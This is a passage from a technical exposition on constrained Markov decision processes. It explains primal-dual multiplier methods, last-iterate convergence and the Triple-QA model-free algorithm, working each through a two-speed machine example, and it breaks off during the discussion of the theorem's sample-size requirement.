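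Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, combine dampening with a margin. In their algorithm, FlexDOME, the margin shrinks no faster than the learner's error, so that after an early period it covers the error in every episode. The excess-only violation then hardly grows at all, and the learner does not need a known safe policy. In return, the regret is higher:

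| Method | Excess-only regret | Excess-only violation | Violation per episode after a million episodes, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programme | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | 0.001 |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | $T^{0.93}$ | $T^{0.93}$ | 0.38 |
| Stradi and colleagues | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | 0.001 |
| Zuo and colleagues | $T^{5/6}$ | nearly constant | 0.000001 |

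Such a bound also limits how many episodes can be seriously unsafe. If the total excess after a million episodes is 1,000, at most 10,000 episodes (1%) exceeded the limit by 0.1 or more. A signed total of 1,000 does not guarantee this, because episodes below the limit offset those above it.

Other recent work extends excess-only guarantees to settings that change between episodes. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) obtains such a guarantee by adding only positive estimates of violation to the multiplier, so a low-cost episode does not lower it. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gives an algorithm whose excess-only violation grows more slowly than $T$ when the costs come from a fixed distribution. If an adversary can change the costs between episodes, its guarantee covers only the signed total.

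All these excess-only results are for episodic problems. Müller and colleagues left the average-reward case open in 2024, and Yu and colleagues proved a bound for it in 2026, but that bound is signed. A continuing task has no episodes, so someone must choose the period over which to measure excess. Single steps are too short because each hot step of the machine costs 1, which is 0.8 over the limit, so even always running slow would accumulate an excess of 0.08 per step. Over blocks of 1,000 steps, chance variation under the even policy adds only about 0.005 per step, compared with 0.075 for an operator who alternates between fast and slow blocks of that length. The best guide to block length is how long the machine can stay too hot before it is damaged.

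## Learning the multiplier: Lagrangian and primal-dual methods

An operator who doesn't know how often each speed heats the two-speed machine can't compute the right penalty for heat, which is 1.25 units of reward per hot step. But the operator can find it by trial, raising the penalty when the machine is hot too often and lowering it when the machine is hot less often than the limit allows. Primal-dual methods automate this search. They improve the policy (the primal variable) for the current multiplier $\lambda$, which is the penalty, and adjust $\lambda$ (the dual variable) based on the constraint violation they observe.

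### The loop

The learner divides time into phases of $N$ steps. In phase $k$ it does the following:

1. It improves the policy for the reward $r-\lambda_k c$, using any method for problems without constraints.
2. It runs the resulting policy $\pi_k$ and estimates its average cost, $\hat J_c(\pi_k)$.
3. It moves the multiplier by a step size $\eta$ times the violation, $\hat J_c(\pi_k)-d$.
4. It sets the multiplier to zero if the result is negative, and to a cap $\Lambda$ if the result is above the cap.

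In symbols,

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\min\big\{\Lambda,\ \max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta(\hat J_c(\pi_k)-d)\}\big\}.$$

If the method in step 1 is model-free, so is the whole loop.

Step 3 is gradient descent on the dual function $D(\lambda)$, the best value of the Lagrangian over all policies for a given $\lambda$. Changing $\lambda$ changes $D$ directly, at the rate $d-J_c$, and indirectly, by changing which policy is best. By the envelope theorem, the indirect effect is zero to first order when the policy is already the best one for $\lambda$. The learner can therefore measure the slope of $D$ by running that policy and recording its cost.

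Borkar (2005) used this theorem in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* to analyse a learner with an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. Panda and Bhatnagar (2023) describe it in *Finite Time Analysis of Constrained Actor Critic and Constrained Natural Actor Critic* as the first actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs with long-run average costs. Borkar's proof covers policies and values stored in tables. It is asymptotic, so it shows that the algorithm converges but not how long that takes.

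On the two-speed machine, suppose that $\eta=0.1$, that $\lambda$ starts at zero, and that step 1 always finds the best policy for the current price. A fast phase has a hot share of 0.5, which is 0.3 over the limit, so it raises $\lambda$ by 0.03. A slow phase is 0.1 under the limit and lowers $\lambda$ by 0.01. The machine runs fast for the first 42 phases, until $\lambda$ reaches 1.26. It soon settles into a cycle:

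| Phase | $\lambda$ | Best policy | Hot share | Change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.24 | always fast | 0.5 | +0.03 |
| 46 | 1.27 | always slow | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 47 | 1.26 | always slow | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 48 | 1.25 | tie, broken in favour of slow | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 49 | 1.24 | always fast | 0.5 | +0.03 |

Together, one fast phase and three slow ones give a hot share of 0.2 and a reward of 0.625, which are exactly the correct values, but neither policy solves the problem alone. If the operator stopped the loop and kept the latest policy, the machine would either be hot half the time or earn a fifth less than it could.

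The cycle comes from a kink in the dual function at its minimum. The function's slope is −0.3 when the multiplier is below 1.25 and +0.1 when it is above, so the updates keep stepping over the minimum.

### The multiplier as a queue

If $\lambda$ starts at zero and step 4 never clips it, $\lambda$ equals $\eta$ times the sum of the per-phase violations so far. When $\lambda$ reaches 1.26, that sum is 12.6, so with phases of 100 steps the machine has had 1,260 more hot steps than the limit allows. After that, $\lambda$ stays near 1.25 and the excess stays near 1,250 hot steps. The learner never makes up for this excess, but averaged over 100,000 steps it is only about 0.0125 per step.

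Starting with $\lambda$ close to 1.25 would avoid most of this early violation. Starting far above 1.25 is safe but loses reward. From $\lambda=20$, the machine would run slow for 1,875 phases before $\lambda$ fell to 1.25, and in each of those phases the average reward per step would be 0.125 lower than under the best policy.

Some algorithms store the total violation itself, in what the literature calls a virtual queue:

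$$Q_{k+1}=\max\{Q_k+\hat J_c(\pi_k)-d,\ 0\},\qquad \lambda_k=\eta\,Q_k .$$

Each phase adds its cost to the queue and subtracts the limit $d$. The queue never shrinks by more than the unused part of the limit, so the total estimated violation after $K$ phases is at most $Q_{K+1}$. If the queue stays bounded, the average violation goes to zero. A virtual queue is a multiplier in different units, with no cap imposed on it. The name comes from the control of communication networks, where real queues hold packets waiting for transmission.

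Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a memory of the accumulated shortfall, and its floor at zero as a limit on the credit for doing better than required. On the machine, 125 slow phases would bring the queue from 12.5 to zero. Further slow phases would earn no credit, so an operator could not run slow for a year and then run fast for months.

### From one bound to two

A short calculation shows how the loop bounds both regret and violation. Let $v_k=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ be the violation in phase $k$, and assume for simplicity that the learner measures it exactly. Let $\pi^*$ be the best feasible policy, with reward $J^*_d$.

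The Lagrangian regret $R_L$ measures how well step 1 does its job. It is the total shortfall of the learner's policies in the Lagrangian, compared with $\pi^*$ at the same prices:

$$R_L=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(L(\pi^*,\lambda_k)-L(\pi_k,\lambda_k)\big).$$

Because $\pi^*$ meets the limit, $L(\pi^*,\lambda_k)\ge J^*_d$, and so

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J^*_d-J_r(\pi_k)\big)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k v_k\ \le\ R_L .$$

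The remaining task is to replace the changing $\lambda_k$ by a fixed price. Take any $\lambda$ between 0 and $\Lambda$. Cutting the multiplier off at 0 or $\Lambda$ can only bring it closer to $\lambda$, so

$$(\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda)^2\le(\lambda_k-\lambda)^2+2\eta v_k(\lambda_k-\lambda)+\eta^2v_k^2 .$$

Adding these inequalities over all phases, with $\lambda_1=0$ and violations of at most 1, makes most of the squares cancel and leaves

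$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\lambda-\lambda_k)v_k\le\frac{\lambda^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta K}{2}.$$

Write $R$ for the total regret and $V$ for the total signed violation, both counted in phases. Adding the two results gives

$$R+\lambda V\ \le\ R_L+\frac{\lambda^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta K}{2}\qquad\text{for every }\lambda\in[0,\Lambda].$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ bounds the regret. Setting $\lambda=\Lambda$ bounds the violation, once we rule out a large negative regret that could hide it. Strong duality does this, because it implies that $R\ge-\lambda^*V$. If $V$ is positive and the cap exceeds $\lambda^*$, the result is

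$$V\le\frac{1}{\Lambda-\lambda^*}\left(R_L+\frac{\Lambda^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta K}{2}\right).$$

With $\eta=1/\sqrt K$, both totals are of order $\sqrt K$ plus the contribution from step 1. The main difficulty in designing an algorithm is therefore keeping $R_L$ small while the policy and its values are still uncertain.

On the machine, $R_L$ is at most zero because step 1 always finds the best policy. With $\eta=0.1$, a cap of 20 and 1,000 phases, the bound on the violation is about 109, while the violation in the example is about 12.5. The guarantee bounds the signed total, so it allows the cycle in which every fourth phase is far over the limit.

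Long phases weaken the guarantee. Each phase has $N$ steps, so a total of order $\sqrt K$ in phases is of order $N\sqrt K=\sqrt{NT}$ in steps. This is still of order $\sqrt T$ if $N$ is fixed, but some average-reward algorithms need longer phases as $T$ grows. With $N=T^{1/3}$, the total becomes $T^{2/3}$. Yu and colleagues identify this term as an obstacle for primal-dual methods in average-reward problems, and avoid it by keeping the running violation in the state. The penalty per unit of further violation rises with the running total and then levels off, much like a capped multiplier, but the reward function on the enlarged state space never changes.

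### Choosing the cap

The bound requires a cap above $\lambda^*$. If the machine's cap were 1, $\lambda$ would rise to 1 and stay there, and the machine would always run fast. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\lambda^*$ is at most $1/\delta$, so a cap of $2/\delta$ is large enough. It also makes the denominator $\Lambda-\lambda^*$ at least $1/\delta$. For the machine this is 20.

Too high a cap also makes values harder to estimate, because the reward $r-\lambda c$ can range over an interval of length $1+\Lambda$, and it lets a few bad cost estimates push $\lambda$ so high that it takes a long time to recover. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier climbs to the cap and stays there. A multiplier stuck at its cap is a sign that the limit is infeasible, the cap is too low or the learner has failed to find a safe policy.

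To use the formula for the cap, the designer needs to know $\delta$ or a lower bound on it. Panda and Bhatnagar require only that the cap be a large positive constant, and they leave its value to the designer. In their 2024 algorithm for several constraints, Müller and colleagues let the cap grow in proportion to $T^{1/14}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes. Their bound on the violation of each constraint includes a term that shrinks as the cap rises. The cap grows slowly, by a factor of about 2.7 after a million episodes.

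### Time scales and step sizes

Few practical algorithms fully solve the problem in step 1 before changing the multiplier. Most update the policy and the multiplier together, with a much smaller step size for the multiplier. The multiplier is then almost constant while the policy adapts, and each multiplier update is based on a nearly optimal policy. An actor-critic method needs a third, even faster time scale for the critic. *Multi Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2021) gives conditions under which updates on any number of time scales converge, and cites constrained actor-critic algorithms as a motivation.

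Panda and Bhatnagar derive step sizes for average-cost problems that are proportional, at step $t$, to $t^{-0.4}$ for the critic, $t^{-0.6}$ for the actor and $t^{-1}$ for the multiplier. After a million steps, ignoring constants, these are about 0.004, 0.00025 and 0.000001.

With a step size of $1/t$, the multiplier is slow to correct errors late in the run. Suppose that after a million steps it is 1 too low and the machine always runs fast. Each further step raises the multiplier by $0.3/t$ on average, so correcting the error takes about 27 million more steps. A constant step size corrects such errors much sooner, but the multiplier then keeps moving around $\lambda^*$ instead of converging.

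Panda and Bhatnagar prove that, with their step sizes, the algorithm takes $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-2.5})$ steps to reach a point where the squared gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to the policy parameters is at most $\varepsilon$ plus an error from the critic's linear approximation. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is 100,000 steps, ignoring constants. A comparable actor-critic without constraints has the same rate.

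However, a policy with a small gradient can still be unsafe. If one parameter sets the log-odds of running the machine fast, the gradient is $f(1-f)(0.5-0.4\lambda)$, where $f$ is the probability of running fast. A policy with $f=0.999$ has a squared gradient of only $2.5\times10^{-7}$ at $\lambda=0$, but it leaves the machine hot half the time. At $\lambda=1.25$ the gradient is zero for every policy. The theorem describes how quickly the updates settle, so a designer needs separate evidence that the policy meets the limit.

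Separating the time scales can also fail in practice. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a primal-dual method on their monitoring problem, in which an agent must spend a third of its time in each of two regions. They set the policy's step size to ten times the multiplier's. Even so, the policy switched regions about 8,000 rollouts after the multiplier crossed the value at which it should have switched. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, and the temporary violation grew with it.

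Average-reward problems add to this lag because every change in $\lambda$ changes the bias that the critic has to learn. The bias for the reward $r-\lambda c$ is the reward bias minus $\lambda$ times the cost bias, so raising $\lambda$ by 0.03 can shift the value differences between states by up to 0.03 times the span of the cost bias. In the machine example this shift is at most 0.05, but with a span of 200 it can reach 6, several times the largest single-step reward.

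### Why smaller steps do not stop the swings

The swings persist even when the policy changes gradually instead of switching abruptly. A common update multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta q)$, where $q$ is the action's current value, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. On the machine, the value of running fast is $0.5-0.4\lambda$ higher than that of running slow, so each update raises the log-odds of running fast by $\eta(0.5-0.4\lambda)$ and the multiplier by $\eta(0.4f-0.1)$.

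Let $f^*=0.25$ and $\lambda^*=1.25$ be the solution, and measure the distance from it by

$$\Phi=\mathrm{KL}(f^*\,\|\,f)+\tfrac12(\lambda-\lambda^*)^2 ,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For small steps, each update changes the KL term by $-0.4\,\eta\,(f-f^*)(\lambda-\lambda^*)$ and the squared term by exactly the opposite amount. The distance therefore stays the same, and the learner circles the solution without getting closer.

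When the step size $\eta$ is small, it sets only the speed of the swings. Small swings around the solution take about 360 updates each with $\eta=0.1$ and 180 with $\eta=0.2$. Starting from $f=0.5$ and $\lambda=0$, the hot share first rises to about 0.44 and then falls to about 0.10, for any small $\eta$. The floor at zero trims the later peaks to about 0.43, but the swings never die out. This explains why changing the learning rate did not help in the simulations by Müller and colleagues. Larger steps make the swings slightly worse, because each update lands a little outside the circle.

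### Mixing the past policies

Since the average over phases is right, a simple remedy is to keep all the policies and choose among them at random. The calculation above proves that this works for average reward, up to an error that shrinks as the number of phases grows. The usual guarantee for discounted and episodic problems is the same. Dropping the early phases reduces this error. The machine's hot share averages about 0.213 over its first 1,000 phases, and almost all of the excess comes from the 42 fast phases at the start.

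Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a mixture requires storing every policy and meets the constraint only on average over the random choice of policy. Ten thousand networks with a million parameters each would take about 40 gigabytes. Drawing a new policy at regular intervals, instead of once at installation, makes each machine's long-run average correct. However, each switch can increase the total cost by as much as the span of the bias, and the machine still spends whole intervals over the limit.

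A single policy with the right average would be better. For the two-speed machine, averaging the action probabilities in each state produces such a policy, but only because the machine's next state does not depend on its current one. In general, the learner has to average the occupancy measures, which it doesn't know. Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not average their policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call finding a compact description of the mixture a difficult problem in itself.

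### Making the last policy safe

Regularisation changes the problem slightly so that the latest policy, or "last iterate", converges. The usual method adds a bonus of $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. For each price there is then only one best policy, which changes smoothly as the price changes. On the machine it runs fast with probability

$$f(\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big((0.4\lambda-0.5)/\tau\big)} .$$

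With $\tau=0.01$, the loop now converges to $\lambda \approx 1.277$, where the machine runs fast with probability 0.25 in both states. Near this value, with $\eta=0.1$, each phase reduces the error in $\lambda$ by about 30%. Once $\lambda$ has settled, the operator can stop the loop and keep the policy.

In larger problems the entropy bonus also pulls the policy away from the best one, so an accurate solution needs a small $\tau$, which makes the policy very sensitive to the multiplier. At $\tau=0.001$, the same step size of 0.1 would overshoot and bring the swings back. The learner must use smaller steps and more of them, which is why guaranteed convergence is slower for last iterates than for mixtures.

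This version of the loop solves the regularised problem in every phase. The 2024 algorithm by Müller and colleagues makes only one policy update per phase. Its term in the square of the multiplier changes the price update to

$$\lambda_{k+1}=(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d),$$

again cut off at zero and the cap. The distance $\Phi$, measured from the solution of the regularised problem, now shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ per update, apart from an error of order $\eta/\tau$. The extra term also pulls the price towards zero, so the policy settles at an average cost of $d+\tau\lambda$, slightly over the limit. For the machine with $\tau=0.01$, this is a hot share of 0.213. The designer can tighten the limit to compensate.

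Lu and colleagues connect the two approaches. Their method makes $j$ policy updates for each update of the multiplier, starting from the previous policy. A small change in the multiplier changes the best policy only slightly, so a few updates are enough to track it. Once the multiplier has converged, the method solves the regularised problem again with the final multiplier and returns the resulting policy. Starting from a good initial policy, it needs $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-(2+3/2^j)})$ updates for an error of $\varepsilon$ in reward and in each constraint. The exponent is 3.5 for $j=1$, 2.75 for $j=2$ and 2.375 for $j=3$.

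These proofs assume that the learner can compute each policy's values exactly or nearly exactly. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, Mondal and Aggarwal (2026) instead count the samples the learner needs, and they allow parameterized policies such as neural networks. Their method uses both an entropy term and a quadratic term.

| Method | Work for an error of $\varepsilon$ | With $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants | Setting |
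|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ updates | 10 billion | episodes, several limits |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update at a time | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ updates | 3,200 | discounted, several limits |
| Lu and colleagues, nearly exact solution each time | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates | 100 | discounted, several limits |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples | 10,000 | discounted, one limit |

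Mondal and Aggarwal's rate applies if the policy class can represent the necessary policies almost perfectly. Lu and colleagues calculate that the class's approximation error must be of order $\varepsilon^6$, or about one in a million for $\varepsilon=0.1$. The proof also assumes that every change in the parameters has a noticeable effect on the action probabilities, an assumption that fails for some common policy classes.

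None of these results covers long-run average reward, and raising the discount factor towards 1 does not extend them to that case. In the analysis by Lu and colleagues, the sensitivity of the dual function to the multiplier includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million at $\gamma=0.99$. Their proof also relies on the discount to shrink the policy's error at each update. In an average-reward problem, fast mixing would have to shrink it instead. The machine example shows that regularisation can work with average reward, but the machine has only two states and mixes in one step at a constant speed. An operator who uses these methods on a larger continuing system should test the final policy's average cost directly.

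### Keeping the multiplier running

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the alternation part of the controller. Their policy takes both the state and $\lambda$ as inputs. During training, the learner draws many values of $\lambda$ instead of updating it by the rule, and learns the best response to each, which is an ordinary unconstrained problem. In operation, the controller measures the cost over a short period, updates $\lambda$ and switches to the response already learned for the new value. Because it does not have to relearn the policy after each change, it avoids the long delay seen in the primal-dual experiment.

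Their proof is for average reward. It assumes that some policy keeps every long-run cost strictly below its limit, that the trained policy is the best response to every multiplier, and that the average cost measured in each period is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run cost. A more technical version replaces the last assumption with a suitable choice of period length. Under these conditions, the long-run average cost of every run meets the limit with probability one, and the average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best, where $B$ bounds the difference between the cost of a step and the limit. For the machine, $B=0.8$, so a step size of $\eta=0.1$ loses at most 0.032 in reward per step.

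In a larger test, an agent moved around a square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. After a million training iterations, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the controller 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and every run met all four requirements.

The drawback is that the controller never settles on one policy. Each fast period still takes the machine over the limit, so a guarantee that counts only excesses would not hold. Shorter periods reduce the harm. If the controller updates $\lambda$ after every step, the machine slows down soon after it gets hot, instead of running fast for a whole period. But a system that mixes slowly needs longer periods, because what happens in a short one depends mostly on its starting state.

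A running multiplier can also adapt to some changes in the machine. If wear raised the chance that a fast step causes heat from 0.5 to 0.7, a fast phase would raise $\lambda$ by 0.05. The controller would then run five slow phases for every fast one and bring the hot share back to 0.2 without retraining.

This adaptation depends on a working cost sensor for as long as the machine runs. If the sensor failed and recorded no heat, $\lambda$ would fall by 0.02 per phase, and the controller would soon run the machine fast all the time.

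## Q-learning with zero violation: the Triple-QA algorithm

The primal-dual loop needs some way to improve the policy for the current multiplier. Triple-QA uses Q-learning for this step, so it needs neither a model nor a simulator. Wei, Liu and Ying presented it in 2022 as the first model-free algorithm for average-reward CMDPs with proven bounds on both regret and violation. For an ergodic process with $S$ states and $A$ actions, they state that if the number of steps $T$ is sufficiently large,

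$$\text{Regret}(T)\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\kappa\sqrt{SA}}{\delta}\,T^{5/6}\right),\qquad \text{Violation}(T)\le 0 .$$

Both totals are expected values, and the violation is signed. The constant $\kappa$ is at least 1 and bounds the span of the reward and cost biases of the best policies. The learner must know $\kappa$ or an upper bound on it in advance. On the two-speed machine, "sufficiently large" means more than $10^{23}$ steps.

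### Two parents

Triple-QA combines two earlier algorithms. One is optimistic Q-learning, which Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues developed for average reward without constraints. Undiscounted values can grow without bound during learning, so the algorithm learns the values of a discounted problem instead, with $\gamma=1-1/H$. The number $H$ is the effective horizon, or roughly how many steps ahead the values reach. Every value starts at $H$, the largest discounted total that rewards between 0 and 1 can produce. After each step, the algorithm moves the value of the action it took towards

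$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a')+b,$$

where the bonus $b$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits to that state and action. Actions with few visits keep inflated values, so the greedy rule picks them, and each trial removes some of the inflation.

Approximating the average-reward problem with a discounted one adds a total loss of order $T/H$, where $H$ is the horizon. Lengthening the horizon reduces this loss but makes the values harder to learn, which adds a loss of about $\sqrt{HT}$. With $H=T^{1/3}$, both losses, and therefore the regret, are of order $T^{2/3}$.

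Triple-QA also builds on Triple-Q, an algorithm for episodic problems that Wei, Liu and Ying (2021) introduced in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The name Triple-Q refers to a Q-table for reward, a second Q-table for the constraint, and a virtual queue. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, the algorithm's regret is $\tilde O(H^4\sqrt{SA}\,T^{4/5}/\delta)$. For large $T$, its signed violation is at most zero, in expectation and with high probability.

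### The algorithm step by step

Wei, Liu and Ying write the constraint in terms of utility rather than cost. With $u=1-c$, an average cost of at most $d$ is the same as an average utility of at least $1-d$. On the machine, a cool step has utility 1, a hot step has utility 0, and the average utility must be at least 0.8.

The learner keeps a table $\hat q_r$ of discounted reward values, a table $\hat q_u$ of discounted utility values, and a virtual queue $Z$. It divides the run into long blocks called frames and holds $Z$ fixed within each one. At every step it does the following:

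1. In state $s$, it takes the action with the largest combined value $\hat q_r(s,a)+\frac{Z}{\eta}\,\hat q_u(s,a)$. The ratio $Z/\eta$ is the multiplier $\lambda$.
2. It observes the reward $r$, the utility $u$ and the next state $s'$, and adds one to $n$, the number of visits to this state and action in the current frame.
3. It updates a running estimate of the reward value, $q_r\leftarrow(1-\alpha_n)\,q_r+\alpha_n\big[r+\gamma\hat v_r(s')+b_n\big]$, and does the same for utility with $u$ and $\hat v_u(s')$.
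4. If neither running estimate exceeds the value in its table, it copies both into the tables. Otherwise it leaves both tables as they are.
5. It finds the action that now has the largest combined value in $s$, and sets $\hat v_r(s)$ and $\hat v_u(s)$ to that action's two table values.

At the end of a frame, the learner averages the estimated utility per step, $(1-\gamma)\hat q_u(s_t,a_t)$, over the frame. With $\bar u$ for this average, the queue update is

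$$Z\leftarrow\max\{0,\;Z+(1-d)+\varepsilon-\bar u\}.$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ tightens the limit from $d$ to $d-\varepsilon$. The learner then resets the visit counts to zero and every table entry to $H$.

The step size and the bonus are

$$\alpha_n=\frac{\chi+1}{\chi+n},\qquad b_n=\kappa\sqrt{\frac{(\chi+1)\,\iota}{\chi+n}},$$

where $\iota$ is a multiple of $\log(\sqrt2\,T)$. The theorem sets everything else as a power of $T$:

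| Setting | Formula | At $T=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon $H$ | $T^{1/6}$ | 10 |
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | $1-1/H$ | 0.9 |
| Frame length | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 steps |
| Number of frames | $T^{1/3}$ | 100 |
| Queue scale $\eta$ | $T^{1/6}$ | 10 |
| Step-size constant $\chi$ | $T^{1/3}$ | 100 |
| Margin $\varepsilon$ | $9\kappa\sqrt{SA\iota}\,/\,T^{1/6}$ | 19 or more on the machine |

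The step size gives more weight to recent observations. After 2,500 visits, the newest observation has a weight of about 0.04, a hundred times its weight in a plain average. This reduces the influence of early targets, which contained inflated values for the next state.

Both tables receive the bonus, so an unfamiliar action looks both rewarding and safe. OptPess-LP, the episodic algorithm that meets the limit from the start, instead inflates the cost of unfamiliar actions. Triple-QA relies on the queue and the margin to make up for the extra cost of exploring later.

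### Why the usual maximum fails

Ordinary Q-learning would update each table with its own maximum over the next actions. For the machine, the reward table would then hold values for running fast from the next step on, and the utility table would hold values for running slow. Together, the tables would suggest that the machine could earn 1 per step while being hot only a tenth of the time, which no policy can achieve.

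The queue would also be wrong, because it takes its utility from the table. Suppose the machine always runs fast, $\gamma=0.9$, and both tables have converged under this faulty rule. The average of $(1-\gamma)\hat q_u$ is then 0.824, which corresponds to a hot share of about 0.18, while the true hot share is 0.5. Without a margin, the queue would stay at zero and the machine would keep running fast.

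Triple-QA avoids this by using the same next action in both tables, the one with the largest combined value. Wei, Liu and Ying call this a SARSA-type update, after an algorithm that learns from the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the maximum value over all actions. The multiplier is constant within a frame, so the combined value still follows optimistic Q-learning for the single reward $r+\lambda u$ and stays optimistic, although the values in either table alone may be too low.

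### Why each frame starts afresh

A change in the multiplier can remove this optimism. After a frame in which the machine ran fast, accurate utility values are around 5, half of the maximum of 10, while a policy of running slow has utility values around 9. If the multiplier then rises, the old tables may undervalue the slow policy, and the learner might never try it. Resetting every entry to $H$ makes the combination optimistic again for any multiplier.

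The drawback is that the learner discards everything in its tables a hundred times during a run of a million steps. This is tolerable with four state-action pairs, but with 400, each pair gets only 25 visits per frame on average. Triple-Q discards less. At the start of each frame, it adds a fixed bonus to the reward values, large enough to cover the change in the multiplier, and resets only the entries that reach the maximum to that maximum.

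### Where the regret comes from

The proof splits the regret at each step into four parts. Let $J^*_{d-\varepsilon}$ be the best average reward under the tightened limit, and let $V_\varepsilon$ be the discounted value of the policy that achieves it. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
J^*_d-r_t ={}& \big(J^*_d-J^*_{d-\varepsilon}\big) && \text{(tightening)}\\
&+\big(J^*_{d-\varepsilon}-(1-\gamma)V_\varepsilon(s_t)\big) && \text{(discounting)}\\
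&+(1-\gamma)\big(V_\varepsilon(s_t)-\hat q_r(s_t,a_t)\big) && \text{(optimism and queue)}\\
&+\big((1-\gamma)\hat q_r(s_t,a_t)-r_t\big) && \text{(estimation).}
\end{aligned}$$

Under Slater's condition, tightening the constraint by $\varepsilon$ reduces the reward by at most $\varepsilon/\delta$ per step. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $T^{-1/6}$, the total loss over $T$ steps is of order $T^{5/6}/\delta$.

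The scaled discounted value differs from the average by at most $(1-\gamma)\kappa=\kappa/H$ per step, which adds up to at most $\kappa T^{5/6}$ over $T$ steps. If the span $\kappa$ is 200, this part of the bound drops below 1 per step only when $T$ exceeds $200^6$, or about $6\times10^{13}$.

**Optimism and queue.** In a problem without constraints, optimism alone would make this part negative. Here only the combined value is optimistic, so the proof needs the queue as well. Let $\bar r$ be the frame's average of $(1-\gamma)\hat q_r(s_t,a_t)$. The learner picks the action with the largest combined value, and that value is, with high probability, at least the combined value of the best policy under the tightened limit. Apart from a small discounting error,

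$$\bar r+\frac Z\eta\,\bar u\;\ge\;J^*_{d-\varepsilon}+\frac Z\eta\,(1-d+\varepsilon).$$

If the reward estimate $\bar r$ is too low, then $\bar u$ must be above its target, and the queue gets shorter. The proof measures this with $Z^2/2$, a Lyapunov function (a quantity whose drift shows whether a system is stable). Over one frame, $Z^2/2$ rises by at most $Z(1-d+\varepsilon-\bar u)+2$. Substituting this into the inequality above gives

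$$J^*_{d-\varepsilon}-\bar r\;\le\;\frac{2-\text{rise in }Z^2/2}{\eta}.$$

When we sum this over all frames, the changes in $Z^2/2$ telescope to a total that cannot be negative, because $Z$ starts at zero. The rest is at most $2/\eta$ per step on average, or $2T^{5/6}$ in total.

**Estimation.** The last part is the difference between the reward values in the table and the rewards the agent collects. It includes the effects of the inflated starting values, the bonuses and the random variation in the next states. Wei, Liu and Ying bound it frame by frame, and the total is again of order $T^{5/6}$, up to logarithmic factors.

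The exponent comes from two opposing bounds on the frame length $L$. For an error of order $T^{-a}$ per step, the discounting and queue parts require $H$ and $\eta$ to be at least $T^{a}$. The estimation part contains a term $H/\chi$, so $\chi$ must be at least $T^{2a}$. It also contains a term $\sqrt{\chi/L}$ from the bonuses, so $L$ must be at least $T^{4a}$. But long frames delay the correction of violations. The excess that the queue has not yet corrected is of order $L\eta$, which must not exceed $T^{1-a}$, so $L$ can be at most $T^{1-2a}$. Both bounds on $L$ hold only if $4a\le1-2a$, which gives $a\le1/6$. A better rate would require a different algorithm or a sharper analysis.

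### How the total violation drops below zero

The queue never falls by more than the utility above its target, so adding up its updates gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T(c_t-d)\;\le\;-\varepsilon T+T^{2/3}Z_{\text{end}}+\sum_{t=1}^T\big((1-\gamma)\hat q_u(s_t,a_t)-u_t\big).$$

The first term is the reduction from the tighter limit, the second is the excess left in the queue at the end, and the third is the table's overestimate of utility.

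The queue stays bounded because a large $Z$ makes the utility table dominate the choice of action. The learner then chooses actions almost entirely for safety, and Slater's condition ensures that the queue shrinks on average. The proof bounds the queue's expected length by $6\eta/\delta$ plus a term that does not grow with $T$. All three terms in the violation are therefore of order $T^{5/6}$, so the constant in $\varepsilon$ has to be large enough for the credit to outweigh the other two.

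With the constants in the published paper, the credit is too small to cover the bound on the estimation error. In units of $\kappa\sqrt{SA\iota}\,T^{5/6}$, the credit is 9, while the bound contains a term of $4\log T$, which is larger than 9 for every $T$ above 9. The logarithm looks removable, because it arises from tracing errors through $H\log T$ future steps and counting each at full weight. Errors $i$ steps later should count only $\gamma^i$ as much, and the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^i$ add up to at most 1. The estimation term would then be 4, and in the machine example the credit would comfortably cover both this term and the queue.

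A very small $\delta$ causes another problem, because the queue term grows as $1/\delta$ while the credit does not. The Triple-Q theorem deals with this by also requiring $T\ge e^{1/\delta}$, but the Triple-QA theorem has no such condition.

### How large is "sufficiently large"?

The theorem requires

$$T\ge\left(\frac{18\,\kappa\sqrt{SA\,\iota}}{\delta}\right)^{6},$$

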